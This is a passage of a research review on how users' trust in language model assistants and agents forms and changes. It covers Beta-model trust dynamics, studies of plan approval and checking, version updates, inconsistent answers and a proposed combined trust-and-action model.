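Approving and correcting an agent's work might teach users when to trust it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency or booking a flight, then carried it out step by step in a simulation.

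The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. In the first, the agent did everything. In the second, participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. The third group could not edit the plan but oversaw its execution, approving each action, giving feedback or specifying a different action. The fourth group could edit the plan and also oversaw its execution.

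After each stage, participants said whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the participant trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. By this measure, trust was calibrated in about half the cases in all four groups.

That average combines tasks with very different results. Trust was calibrated in 75 to 97 percent of cases when the agent's original plan was correct, but in 3 to 27 percent when it was flawed, depending on the task and group. The original plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three, so a person who trusted every plan would also have scored 50 percent. Most participants apparently came close to doing that. He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they were clearly organised and looked plausible.

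Overseeing the execution did not improve calibration either. In the main analysis, which excluded cases where participants had made the plan worse, trust in the outcome was calibrated in 64 to 66 percent of cases in every group. Taking part also had no significant effect on general trust in the agent, measured with a questionnaire at the end.

Its effect on results depended on the task. The table gives the share of participants in each group who got a correct outcome.

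| Task | Agent's original plan | Agent does everything | User edits plan | User oversees execution | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | – | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

For the currency exchange, the agent put two transactions into one step and then carried out only one of them. Some participants fixed this by splitting the step. For the alarms, the plan was already good, and participants who edited it made it worse. The trip plan was also sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and some participants who oversaw the execution corrected it. The differences between the overall averages were not significant.

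Participants who could edit the plan were less confident in it, and those who oversaw its execution were less confident in that stage. They also found the work more demanding. Their lower confidence did not help them tell good plans from bad ones.

The researchers decided who took part, so the experiment shows how involvement affects trust, not how trust affects involvement. For a trust model, the main lesson is that users can approve a step without having judged it correctly. Even with a fully correct plan, the agent produced a wrong outcome about a third of the time, so a user who approved the plan and then stopped checking would have missed many failures. A newer agent would probably fail less often, but its remaining errors might be just as hard to spot.

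### What users learn from checking only some answers

Checking affects trust as well as depending on it, because a user discovers many errors only by looking for them. Suppose an assistant is right 70 percent of the time. A user checks a randomly chosen share c of its answers, finds every error in those, and counts all the unchecked answers as successes. The success rate that this user sees is

1 − 0.3c

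It is 70 percent if the user checks everything, 85 percent if they check half, and 94 percent if they check a fifth. Checks often miss some errors, which makes the rate higher still.

In the earlier formula for perceived success, h is now 1 and f is 1 − c, so the difference a user sees between two systems is the true difference multiplied by c. If a user checks a fifth of the answers, systems that are right 95 and 75 percent of the time appear to be right 99 and 95 percent of the time.

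The error grows if people check less as they trust the system more. Let c equal 1 − trust, so a user with trust of 0.6 checks 40 percent of answers. That user sees a success rate of 88 percent, so their trust rises, they check less, and the rate they see rises further. In a Beta model with equal weights, trust stops rising only at 1. If α starts at 6 and β at 4, with weights of 1, trust would reach about 0.92 after 90 answers and 0.98 after 990, even though the assistant is wrong 30 percent of the time.

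Giving failures more weight slows this drift and can stop it. For an assistant that is right 70 percent of the time, trust still approaches 1 unless a failure counts more than about 3.3 times as much as a success. If a failure counts four times as much, trust would settle at 0.78. Regular checking also limits trust. A user who weighs successes and failures equally but always checks at least a tenth of answers would end up with trust of 0.97. Pyae's survey suggests that many people keep checking, since users with more trust did not clearly check less.

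The drift also depends on counting unchecked answers as successes. A user could instead update trust only after checking an answer. With equal weights, trust would then settle at the correct value of 0.70, but more slowly, because a user who checks a fifth of answers needs 500 answers to get 100 results. A user who updated trust this way but checked less as it rose would still end up checking 30 percent of answers.

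People may also fill in the results they did not see. *Constructivist Coding*, a 2007 article in *Psychological Science*, reports experiments in which people received feedback on only some outcomes. The missing feedback did not make their later decisions worse, and they constructed part of what they learned from their general knowledge of the task. In the Beta model, a user with trust of 0.9 could count each unchecked answer as nine tenths of a success and one tenth of a failure. This leaves trust at 0.9 but increases the total counts of successes and failures, so each later failure lowers trust less.

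The table compares the three methods' average results for a user who starts with too much trust (α = 9, β = 1), gives successes and failures equal weight, and checks a fifth of the answers.

| Treatment of unchecked answers | Trust at the start | After 90 answers | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Fill them in from current trust | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
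| Ignore them | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The experiments in *Constructivist Coding* favour the two methods that lead to the right value, because counting every unseen outcome as a success should have made decisions worse. Jones and colleagues' students also seem not to have counted every answer as a success, since their reliance hardly changed without feedback. But all these experiments were short, and participants had reason to think about whether answers were right. Someone who uses an assistant every day and never hears of a problem may come to count every answer as a success.

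These calculations assume that users choose which answers to check at random, but they usually don't. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear. Suppose this person receives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and checks the 20 that look strangest. If 12 of those 20 are wrong, ignoring the unchecked answers gives a success rate of 40 percent instead of the true 70 percent, while counting them as successes gives 88 percent. A user who ignores unchecked answers could therefore undertrust an assistant because they are good at spotting suspicious answers.

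How a system presents its answers can also affect which ones people check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* recorded when participants clicked on links or searched the web to check a language model's answers. With one display of the model's uncertainty, participants checked right answers less often than wrong ones. The display that most increased agreement with the model differed from the one that most reduced checking, so a modeller can't infer how much people check from how often they agree. To predict what users learn, a trust model needs a record of which answers they checked and what they found, but chat logs often contain neither.

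## Early attempts to model trust in language model assistants

Researchers have begun to build trust models for AI advice and conversation, but have fitted few of them to data from people using a language model. Of seven attempts from 2023 to 2026, one followed people's trust in a real language model turn by turn, and another included a single study that used a real language model. Four used a simulated assistant, a scripted voice agent or an image-recognition aid. The seventh is a computer simulation with no human data. Jones and colleagues ran experiments with real language models, but they compared groups of people and did not write an equation for trust.

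Some researchers have kept the Beta model almost unchanged, as Biswas and colleagues did for their benchmark. *Learning to Lie* (2025) extends it to several people who share one AI assistant in a game. Each person has their own α and β, which both start at 1. With weights of 1 for a success and 3 for a failure, one success would raise trust from 0.50 to 0.67 and one failure would lower it to 0.20. Early outcomes therefore affect trust much more than they did for the user in the earlier examples, but someone still has to count successes and failures.

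### Estimating trust from bets and speech

Dhuliawala and colleagues used their 2023 betting game to study confident errors and to build models of trust. A program generated the assistant's answers and stated confidence from preset probabilities, so no language model took part. They measured trust by the size of each participant's bet. The trust models used the assistant's stated confidence, the participant's earlier bets and decisions, and the number of questions so far as inputs.

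The best of these models was a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates it after every question. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested it on about 18 people whose data they had left out of training. It correctly predicted whether a person would accept an answer 85 percent of the time, three percentage points better than a model that used only stated confidence. The network's predictions of bet size were off by an average of 1.8 cents, compared with 3.2 cents for always guessing the same amount.

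The network therefore predicted new people's bets better than a simple baseline did, but it may have done so largely by learning their habits. In a simpler model of the same bets, the average of a person's earlier bets accounted for 63 percent of the inputs' importance and the assistant's stated confidence for 31 percent. Someone who always bets five cents is easy to predict without any theory of how trust changes. A fairer baseline would have predicted each bet from the person's average so far.

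Bets, as a measure of trust, also did not fall steadily when Dhuliawala and colleagues increased the number of confident errors. They fell by 0.5 cents after one error (not significant), 1.4 cents after five and 0.9 cents after nine. In the Beta model, nine failures should lower trust more than five. But participants could also bet against the assistant, and their later earnings kept falling, from 207 cents with no confident errors to 158 with five and 118 with nine.

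In *Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations*, Li (2023) estimated trust from what people said and how they said it. In the experiment, 24 participants ran the carbon dioxide removal system of a simulated space station with advice from Bucky, a voice agent that followed a scripted decision tree. Every participant experienced two conditions, one in which Bucky's recommendations were always right and one in which they were right 20 percent of the time. After each of 12 events, Bucky asked six questions, including how the participant would describe its performance. The participant then filled in a trust questionnaire.

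Li's model used 20 features of each reply, such as how positive the words were and how much the pitch varied, to estimate the questionnaire score. The best version was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It explained 71 percent of the variation in trust among people left out of training, compared with 26 percent for a linear model. The best model that used only words explained 37 percent, and the best that used only voice explained 41 percent.

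Li did not report how well the agent's reliability alone would have predicted trust. Average trust was 5.78 out of 7 with the reliable agent and 4.37 with the unreliable one. Given the spread of scores within each condition, reliability would explain about 26 percent of the variation in trust. People's replies therefore seem to have predicted their trust much better than the agent's reliability did.

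However, this method estimates trust afresh from each reply. It is not a trust-dynamics model because it has no rule for how trust will change after the next success or failure. Its material was also unusually helpful because Bucky kept asking people to assess its performance. A request to shorten an email would contain fewer clues about trust. Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues* describes a newer tool, from researchers at three American universities, for analysing how a chatbot gains or loses trust during a conversation.

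Li also studied why people who use the same automation can trust it to very different degrees. Adding measures of people's general tendency to trust and their complacency raised the variation explained by a regression only from 40 to 41 percent. A model in which the effect of reliability differed between people and changed with experience explained 84 percent. That figure measures how well the model fitted the people whose data were used to build it. To apply it to a new person, a modeller would first have to learn how strongly that person reacts to errors.

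### Adding a memory of past experience

In *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations*, Fer, Lafond and colleagues (2025) used running totals of past experience, as the Beta model does, but fed them into standard regression methods.

Fifty-three volunteers took part in five sessions, with two days between sessions. Each session had 30 images. For each image, the volunteers decided whether a soldier was present, saw a recommendation from an image-recognition aid, and then made a final decision. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 before the first image and after every ten images.

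The next day, all participants saw how their score compared with the best and worst scores. One group received no other feedback. Another also learned how well they and the aid had scored overall, and a third also saw the right answers for six of the images, with an explanation of the aid's recommendations. Most participants therefore never learned whether a particular recommendation had been right, which makes the experiment more like everyday use of an assistant than most laboratory studies are.

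The first version of the model used ten inputs, including the participant's initial trust, identification number, and type of feedback. It also used how often the aid disagreed with the participant's first decision and how often the final decision matched the recommendation. Both can be measured without knowing the right answer. Fer and colleagues then gave the model a memory by adding up the changing inputs from the start of the study. Their most accurate method was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions.

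| Model | Variation in held-out trust ratings explained |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, no memory | 52% |
| Decision tree, no memory | 65% |
| Decision tree, with memory | 70% |
| Decision tree, with memory but no participant number | 61% |
| Decision tree, with memory but no initial trust | 52% |

Memory helped the decision tree, but less than information about the participant's identity or initial trust in the aid. When Fer and colleagues first added the running totals to all six methods, the decision tree and a neural network improved, while the other four performed the same or worse.

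Two of the running totals compared the aid's errors with the participant's own, so they are the closest equivalent to the success and failure counts in the Beta model. Removing either one slightly improved the predictions, but this doesn't show that people ignored the aid's errors. The predictions may have improved because each total applied to only one group and was zero for everyone else.

The held-out ratings came from people whose other ratings the model had already seen, since otherwise an identification number could not have helped. The 70 percent therefore shows how well the model predicts missing ratings from people it has already seen, and the model might do much worse with new people. Fer and colleagues did not compare the model with simply using a person's previous or average rating, either of which might have predicted trust well.

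In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tested whether a system could infer users' trust without asking them. Participants worked through 30 problems, which were diagnoses for doctors and school science questions for everyone else. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw the assistant's advice and stated confidence, gave a final answer and learned the correct one. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Most of the studies used a simulated assistant that was right 71 or 64 percent of the time, and one used a real language model.

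Doctors relied on the simulated assistant more when they trusted it more. They accepted 26 percent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason then tested both simple rules and trained models that estimated trust from the interactions alone. None was accurate enough to identify the moments when trust was especially high or low. This result is discouraging for the older approach because the experiment met most of its assumptions, with one task, clear right answers and immediate feedback. Guo and Yang's more accurate predictions also used each person's own trust ratings, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't collect.

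### Adding difficulty and ability

None of these models separates a task's difficulty from the system's ability. In *A new model for calculating human trust behavior during human-AI collaboration*, Ding, Pan and colleagues (2025) included both in one equation and tested it on 21 people.

Participants watched five balls move towards a point and chose the one that would arrive first. The task was harder when the balls would arrive closer together. After 100 trials alone, each participant did three blocks of 100 with advice from a simulated AI, which was right 90, 80 or 60 percent of the time depending on the block. On each trial, they either let the AI decide or kept their own answer. If they let the AI decide, they won 30 points when it was right and lost 30 when it was wrong. If they kept their own answer, they won or lost 10.

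In the model, a user perceives the difficulty of a task imperfectly, so they consider several possible levels of difficulty. Trust in the AI is the average of its chances of success at those levels, weighted by how likely each level seems:

trust = sum of P(difficulty level | what the user perceives) × P(AI is right | difficulty level)

The second term depends on the user's estimate of the AI's ability, which changes after each outcome. The model calculates self-confidence in a similar way from the perceived difficulty and the user's own skill. It then compares the expected points from the two choices:

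let the AI decide: 30 × (2 × trust − 1)

keep own answer: 10 × (2 × self-confidence − 1)

Someone with trust of 0.7 and self-confidence of 0.9 expects 12 points from the AI and 8 from their own answer, so they should let the AI decide even though they think they are more likely to be right than it is. A rule that only compared trust with self-confidence would predict the opposite. The last step converts the difference in expected points into a probability of relying on the AI, and allows for some people being more willing to rely on it than others.

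The model matched 97.6 percent of participants' choices on average, ranging from 92 to 100 percent. But Ding and colleagues estimated most of each person's parameters from the same choices the model was meant to predict, and they set each person's cut-off between relying and not relying to maximize correct predictions. The figure therefore measures how well the model describes the choices used to fit it. They did not test it on new choices or compare it with a simpler model.

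A simpler model that predicted people would always rely on the AI might have been right most of the time and done nearly as well. Someone who always let the AI decide would average 24 points per trial in the 90 percent block and 18 in the 80 percent block, while a perfect participant working alone could average only 10. The four participants whose choices the trust model matched perfectly also had the highest fitted readiness to rely on the AI regardless of expected points. If they almost always relied on it, a model could match their choices without a theory of trust.

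The update rule is also questionable. A standard learning rule compares each outcome, scored 1 or 0, with the chance of success the user expected. The rule printed by Ding and colleagues instead compares the outcome with the user's estimate of the AI's noise, where less noise means greater ability. Suppose a user expects the AI to be right 90 percent of the time, the estimated noise is 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.033, close to the fitted values. The standard rule would lower trust by 0.030 after a failure and raise it by 0.003 after a success. The printed rule would lower it by only 0.010 and raise it by 0.023, so this user would react more to success than to failure, the reverse of the negativity bias in earlier experiments.

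The model also assumes that tasks that are hard for people are hard for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people tend to believe this. It was true in the ball task because Ding and colleagues designed their AI to make more errors on harder trials, and they told participants about this pattern. The model would need a separate difficulty scale for the AI to describe an assistant that solves a problem people find hard and then fails one they find easy.

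Participants may not always have been able to see whether the AI's advice was right, either. The model revises its estimate of the AI after every trial based on whether the advice was right. But if a participant rejected the advice and picked the wrong ball, they could not tell from their score alone whether the AI had picked the right one.

### Trust that rises turn by turn

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tracked trust in a real language model. They asked 302 native English speakers to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words within 30 minutes. Participants could ask GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for help as often as they liked. Before each new request and at the end, they rated from 1 to 7 their trust in the model to support them in the task and their confidence that they could complete it alone.

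The researchers fitted a regression with a separate trust level and rate of change for each person. On average, trust rose by 0.111 points per turn, and it rose slightly faster among people who were more confident in their own writing. The regression has no term for the language model's successes or failures. Nobody scored the quality of the language model's replies, and an essay has no single correct answer to serve as outcome feedback.

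This makes it the only one of the seven attempts that models real language model use without outcomes, but it gives little evidence about what changes trust. Participants may have liked the replies or become used to the assistant. The data can't separate these explanations without a record of what participants thought of each reply.

The regression is also a weak basis for prediction, and Park, Arvi and colleagues did not test it on new people. Trust rose by an average of 0.14 points between ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Predicting no change would therefore give a typical error of about 0.73 points per turn, and adding the average rise would reduce this only to 0.72. The straight line also has no upper limit, so someone who started at 6 and gained 0.111 points per turn would pass the top of the scale in ten turns, and the longest conversation had 25.

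Park, Arvi and colleagues counted a change in trust only if it was at least two points. By that rule, 76.5 percent of participants had stable trust, 15.6 percent ended higher and 1 percent ended lower. The rest moved by at least two points and then returned close to where they had started. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.0 on average, compared with about 6.0 for the stable group. The rule accounts for part of this difference, because someone who starts at 6 or 7 cannot gain two points on this scale.

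A 2026 simulation, *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI*, shows one way trust could rise without better answers. It uses system dynamics, a method that describes a process as feedback loops and calculates how they develop over time. In the first loop, perceived performance, feelings about the assistant and use of it reinforce one another, so trust grows. Other processes then slow the growth, including emotional habituation, in which feelings weaken with repeated use. Simulated trust rises and then levels off while the assistant's performance stays the same.

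The shape of this curve is weak evidence for the feedback loops, because the Beta model produces it too. If the user from the earlier examples (α = 6, β = 4, with weights of 1 for successes and 3 for failures) has an assistant that succeeds 95 percent of the time, average trust rises from 0.60 to about 0.74 after 10 answers and 0.82 after 50, then levels off near 0.86. Trust rises this way even though the assistant's performance never changes and the model has no terms for feelings or habits.

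A later fall in trust would be more informative. In the simulation, trust can fall without any change in performance, while in the Beta model this user's average trust keeps moving towards 0.86. If people's trust rose and then fell while they continued to judge the answers equally good, the Beta model would be incomplete. To test this, researchers would need ratings of both trust and individual answers over a long period.

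### The attempts and the five assumptions

The table shows whether each attempt used human data to test a model without one of the five assumptions behind the older models.

| Attempt | System people used | Outcomes users can't see | Outcomes beyond right or wrong | Several tasks | A separate rule for reliance | A system that changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Simulated assistant | No | No | No | No, bets stand in for trust | Partly, a brief run of misleading answers |
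| Li | Scripted voice agent | No | No | No | No | Partly, two levels of reliability |
| Fer and colleagues | Image-recognition aid | Partly, limited feedback the next day | Partly, total errors | No | No | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Simulated AI | No | No | Partly, one task at several levels of difficulty | Yes, for two options | Partly, three levels of reliability |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Simulated assistant, plus one study with a language model | No | No | No | Partly, compared trust with reliance | No |
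| Park, Arvi and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Yes, but without modelling outcomes | No | No | No | No |
| System-dynamics simulation | None | No | No | No | No | No |

Dhuliawala and colleagues used both mathematics and trivia questions in one experiment, but their predictive models had no input for the type of question. Soh and colleagues tested multi-task models that did have an input for the type of task, but those models described trust in robots and cars.

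None of the seven attempts tested a trust model on people who used a real language model for several kinds of task. None scored individual answers as partly right, predicted when users would edit or check an answer, or followed the same users through an update to their assistant.

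## What an adequate model would have to contain

The Beta model assumes that a machine's reliability never changes, which Guo and Yang list among its limitations. A general-purpose assistant breaks this assumption when its developers replace the underlying model, when it gives different answers to the same prompt, and when its behaviour shifts during a long conversation.

### When a new version arrives

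Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reports that Neon replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app. People who had learned what Argon did well were now using a different model in the same app.

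New versions of a model usually score higher on average but can get worse at particular things. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked old and new versions of two small open-weight models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Llama 3. Its accuracy rose by more than sampling noise on 11.0 percent of the questions and fell by more than noise on 10.3 percent. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with gains on 15.3 percent of questions and losses on 12.7 percent. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law. Some of the losses may be statistical artefacts, since a near-perfect score on a question has more room to fall than to rise, and chance could have produced as many losses as Qwen had.

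Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, showed how such changes can hurt users. They paid online workers to sort 150 objects with an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. They could make money only by learning which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

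Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85 percent. Workers did better if the new version made no new errors. If it started failing on objects it used to get right, they did worse than workers whose AI had not changed. A model with one trust value would predict rising trust after either update, but workers whose AI made new errors needed to trust it less on some objects and more on others.

Users may not notice when an update makes a system worse. In Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat's *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), 280 people corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls on a grid. The researchers warned them that updates could make the agent worse. One group compared the old and new agents on the grid where they had just given corrections. When an update had made the agent worse overall, this group picked the better version only 42 percent of the time. Another group compared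 the two agents on a grid where their scores differed most, and picked the better version 73 percent of the time.

### Different answers to the same prompt

*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked five language models each of 270 questions ten times. GPT 5.5 was consistent on 97.0 percent of the questions and Claude 4.7 on 92.2 percent. Even highly rated answers could conflict. Claude 4.7 answered once that a secure web connection (HTTPS) guarantees both encryption and the site's domain, and another time that it guarantees only encryption. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) notes that a model can express high confidence in a recommendation and still reverse it when someone repeats or rewords the question.

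The Beta model can handle random variation because it treats reliability as a probability. Modeling what users infer from repeated answers is harder. Llama 4 was as consistent as GPT 5.5, at 97.4 percent, but its answers had the lowest average quality of the five models (6.7 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for GPT 5.5). A user who asked everything twice and counted each matching pair as a success would trust Llama 4 and GPT 5.5 about equally. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), earlier research found that people were more sensitive to the consistency of a language model's answers than to their correctness. A trust model should give matching answers little weight and contradictions more, because a contradiction shows that at least one of the answers is wrong.

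### Behaviour that drifts during a conversation

*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether people can predict and follow changes in a chatbot's behaviour. Each of 246 adults in the United States had two ten-minute conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, which acted as a helpful assistant in one and a bolder character willing to role-play in the other.

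Before each conversation, participants read the chatbot's instructions and predicted its behaviour on six scales, such as unempathetic to empathetic and sycophantic to honest. Afterwards they rated how it had behaved. The researchers compared these ratings with scores from −1 to 1, which they calculated from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text.

In the first conversation, participants' predictions for the assistant had a typical error of 0.57, and their ratings afterwards had an error of 0.64 against its average behaviour. For the role-playing character, the errors were 0.63 and 0.69. Talking to the chatbot therefore did not bring people's impressions closer to the scores.

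In the second conversation, some participants also saw a chart of the scores. One group's chart showed only the starting values, and another's changed after every message. People with either chart made somewhat smaller errors than people with none (by 0.36 standard deviations), and the changing chart helped more than the fixed one. Over the whole study, participants who never saw a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. Their trust in it rose by 0.27 points.

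These results show that people did not track the activation scores, which do not measure correctness. The scores may also differ from what a reader would see in the text. One participant gave the chatbot the highest possible empathy rating after a conversation in which its replies read as supportive, yet its empathy score was negative on every turn. The charts also displayed the same scores that the researchers used to judge participants' accuracy. The study is therefore weaker evidence that users would miss a change that mattered to them.

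### A rule for forgetting

A trust model can allow for change by giving older outcomes less weight. Before adding each new outcome, it multiplies both totals by a memory factor γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, every outcome keeps its full weight. If γ is 0.9, an outcome has 90 percent of its original weight after one more answer, 81 percent after two and about 12 percent after 20.

Suppose an assistant gets 60 of its first 100 answers right, and a new version then gets 18 of 20 right. The plain average over all 120 answers is 65 percent, far below the new version's 90 percent. With γ at 0.9, the latest 20 answers carry about 88 percent of the weight. The estimate is then about 86 percent if right answers are evenly spread within each version.

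Forgetting makes the estimate noisier when the system's reliability has not changed. The last column of the table shows the typical error after 120 answers from a system that is right 90 percent of the time throughout.

| Memory factor γ | Estimate after the update | Typical error with no update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 2.7 points |
| 0.98 | 71% | 3.3 points |
| 0.9 | 86% | 6.9 points |

Forgetting also weakens stabilization, because the totals stop growing. Suppose a user gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, and the machine is right nine times in ten. In the ordinary Beta model, a failure after 100 answers lowers this user's trust by less than 0.02. With γ at 0.9, a failure lowers trust by about 0.16, however long the user has used the machine. But if an update left the machine failing half the time, ten answers would lower trust to about 0.37, compared with 0.67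 without forgetting.

People give recent outcomes more weight. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with help from an automated aid. After each classification, the students learned whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that its next answer would be right. In seven of the eight groups, the aid's reliability changed without warning.

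The researchers compared eight models of how the students learned, including a Beta model that gave every outcome the same weight, whether old or new, success or failure. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the Beta model fit best for no more than 9 percent in any group. It fit best for only 4 percent in the group whose aid stayed 75 percent reliable, so forgetting was common even when the aid's reliability did not change. Unequal weights for success and failure might have improved the Beta model's fit, but they could not have made recent outcomes count more than old ones.

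The most successful model keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and each moves a fixed fraction of the way towards every new outcome. The student reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, because a difference that large suggests that the aid has changed.

Suppose both estimates start at 0.90, the slow one moves 3 percent of the way toward each outcome and the fast one 36 percent, and the threshold is 0.33. These values are close to the averages in the first experiment. After one failure, the estimates are 0.87 and 0.58, and the student reports 0.87. After a second failure in a row, they are 0.85 and 0.37, and the student reports 0.37. The student barely reacts to an isolated error but responds to two in a row as if the aid had changed.

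### One combined model

A combined model can keep the Beta model's totals and add the missing parts. For each task x, the user starts with totals α₀ and β₀(x), where β₀(x) is larger for tasks that look harder. S(x) and F(x) are the successes and failures that experience has added. The user's trust in the system for task x is

trust(x) = (α₀ + S(x)) / (α₀ + S(x) + β₀(x) + F(x))

After an answer on task y, the totals for every task x change as follows:

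new S(x) = γ·S(x) + similarity(x, y)·e·q·w_s

new F(x) = γ·F(x) + similarity(x, y)·e·(1 − q)·w_f

- **Task similarity** allows for the partial carry-over that Soh and colleagues found with robots. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents would never trust ChatGPT with important questions in unfamiliar areas but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases.
- **Perceived quality**, q, is the share of the answer that the user judges right. It allows for missed errors and partly right answers, since planted flaws of different kinds lowered trust by different amounts.
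- **Strength of evidence**, e, is 1 if the user has checked the answer or received outcome feedback, and a smaller number u if they have only read it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, reliance hardly responded to an assistant's record without feedback.
- **Forgetting**, γ, reflects the preference for recent outcomes that Strickland and colleagues found.

Cues in the answer then change trust in that answer alone. They multiply its odds by the same g^c as in the earlier model of wording. Steyvers and colleagues found that confident wording raised people's estimates, which supports this part of the model.

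The last part predicts what the user does. For each available action,

expected cost = κ·effort + (1 − trust)·(cost if the answer is wrong)

where κ is how much the user minds effort. The chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(−λ × expected cost), so a larger λ means that the user chooses the cheapest action more consistently. Chen and colleagues also combined trust with costs, but for only two actions. Claude Code users, who switched off approvals and interrupted more as they gained experience, show why a model of agents needs more.

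Suppose a user asks for a summary of a contract and starts with totals of 6 and 4. The summary sounds fully confident and g is 2, so trust in it rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Accepting a wrong summary would cost 60 minutes. Checking takes 5 minutes, plus 20 to repair a wrong summary, and writing one from scratch takes 20. With κ at 1 and λ at 0.2 per minute, the model predicts:

| Action | Expected cost | Chance of choosing it |
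|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 minutes | 24% |
| Check | 10 minutes | 67% |
| Write it from scratch | 20 minutes | 9% |

If the user checks the summary and judges three quarters of it right, trust in later summaries falls to 0.59 with the usual weights of 1 and 3. If they accept it without checking, think all of it is right and have a u of 0.1, trust rises only slightly, to 0.604.

This version leaves out several possible additions. Wording could have a lasting effect on trust, but no experiment has separated that from its effect on trust in the current answer. Failures on easy tasks could reduce trust more than failures on hard ones, but Anthis and colleagues found no clear effect of this kind on people's bids to use an AI tool. Two-speed forgetting would help distinguish a brief drift in one conversation from a lasting change of version, but it would add two parameters.

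### What trust ratings alone cannot show

The Beta model has four parameters for each user, and the combined model has eleven. A fair comparison would give the Beta model the combined model's rule for choosing actions, which would raise its count to six.

| Parameters | What they describe | In the Beta model? | Data needed besides trust ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₀, β₀ | Starting totals | Yes | None |
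| w_s, w_f | Weights of success and failure | Yes | Outcomes as the user saw them |
| m | How much β₀(x) rises with difficulty | No | How hard each task looks |
| γ | Forgetting | No | A long record of outcomes, preferably including an update |
| ℓ | How far experience spreads between tasks | No | A measure of how different the tasks are |
| u | Weight of an unchecked answer | No | Which answers the user checked |
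| g | Response to wording | No | Wording that does not always match correctness |
| κ, λ | Dislike of effort, consistency of choice | No | The user's actions and their costs |

Different values of some of these parameters can predict the same levels of trust. Even in the original Beta model, multiplying α₀, β₀, w_s and w_f by ten leaves every predicted level unchanged. The right scale can be estimated only from the scatter of the ratings, because larger values make the Beta distribution narrower.

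If a user never checks anything and thinks every answer is right, only the product of u and w_s affects trust. Setting u to 0.1 and w_s to 2 gives the same predictions as setting them to 0.2 and 1. Ratings contain no information about κ and λ because these affect only actions.

A sharp fall in trust after one error could mean that failures weigh heavily or that the user's memory is short. If the next answers are right, trust recovers quickly when memory is short, because the error soon fades, but slowly when the failure weight w_f is large and the user forgets nothing. A researcher who collects a rating only after every 50 answers could easily confuse the two explanations.

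Even frequent ratings may not reveal how people learn. Strickland and colleagues point out that someone who averages past outcomes, giving recent ones more weight, behaves much like someone who recalls a few mostly recent outcomes each time. When they added two parameters for bias in how people report probabilities, some of the fits failed.

### The case for simple models

A model can describe people better without extra parameters, which supporters of simple models can argue make it harder to explain and more likely to mistake noise for a pattern. In the ship experiments, the equal-weight Beta model and a one-speed forgetting rule each had two learning parameters, and the forgetting rule fitted better in all eight groups. The two-speed rule has four and was best in seven of the eight, even after the measure of fit penalised it for the extra two. This supports adding forgetting to a trust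 model. The other additions have not passed a comparable test together.

Scarce data are a stronger reason to prefer a simple model, since ordinary chatbots don't collect trust ratings. Guo and Yang needed few ratings from each new person because they also used other users' data. The average error was 0.076 with ratings on the first five trials and every tenth trial after that, and fell only to 0.068 with ratings on the first 40 trials.

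The combined model could use data from other users in the same way. It might use the same γ, g and ℓ for everyone and adapt only the starting totals to each person. But Guo and Yang had too few participants to estimate how just four parameters vary together, so they assumed the parameters were independent. Estimating this for eleven parameters would require many more people, all using the assistant for similar tasks. For a new user with few ratings, the simple model may well predict better even if it describes learning less accurately.

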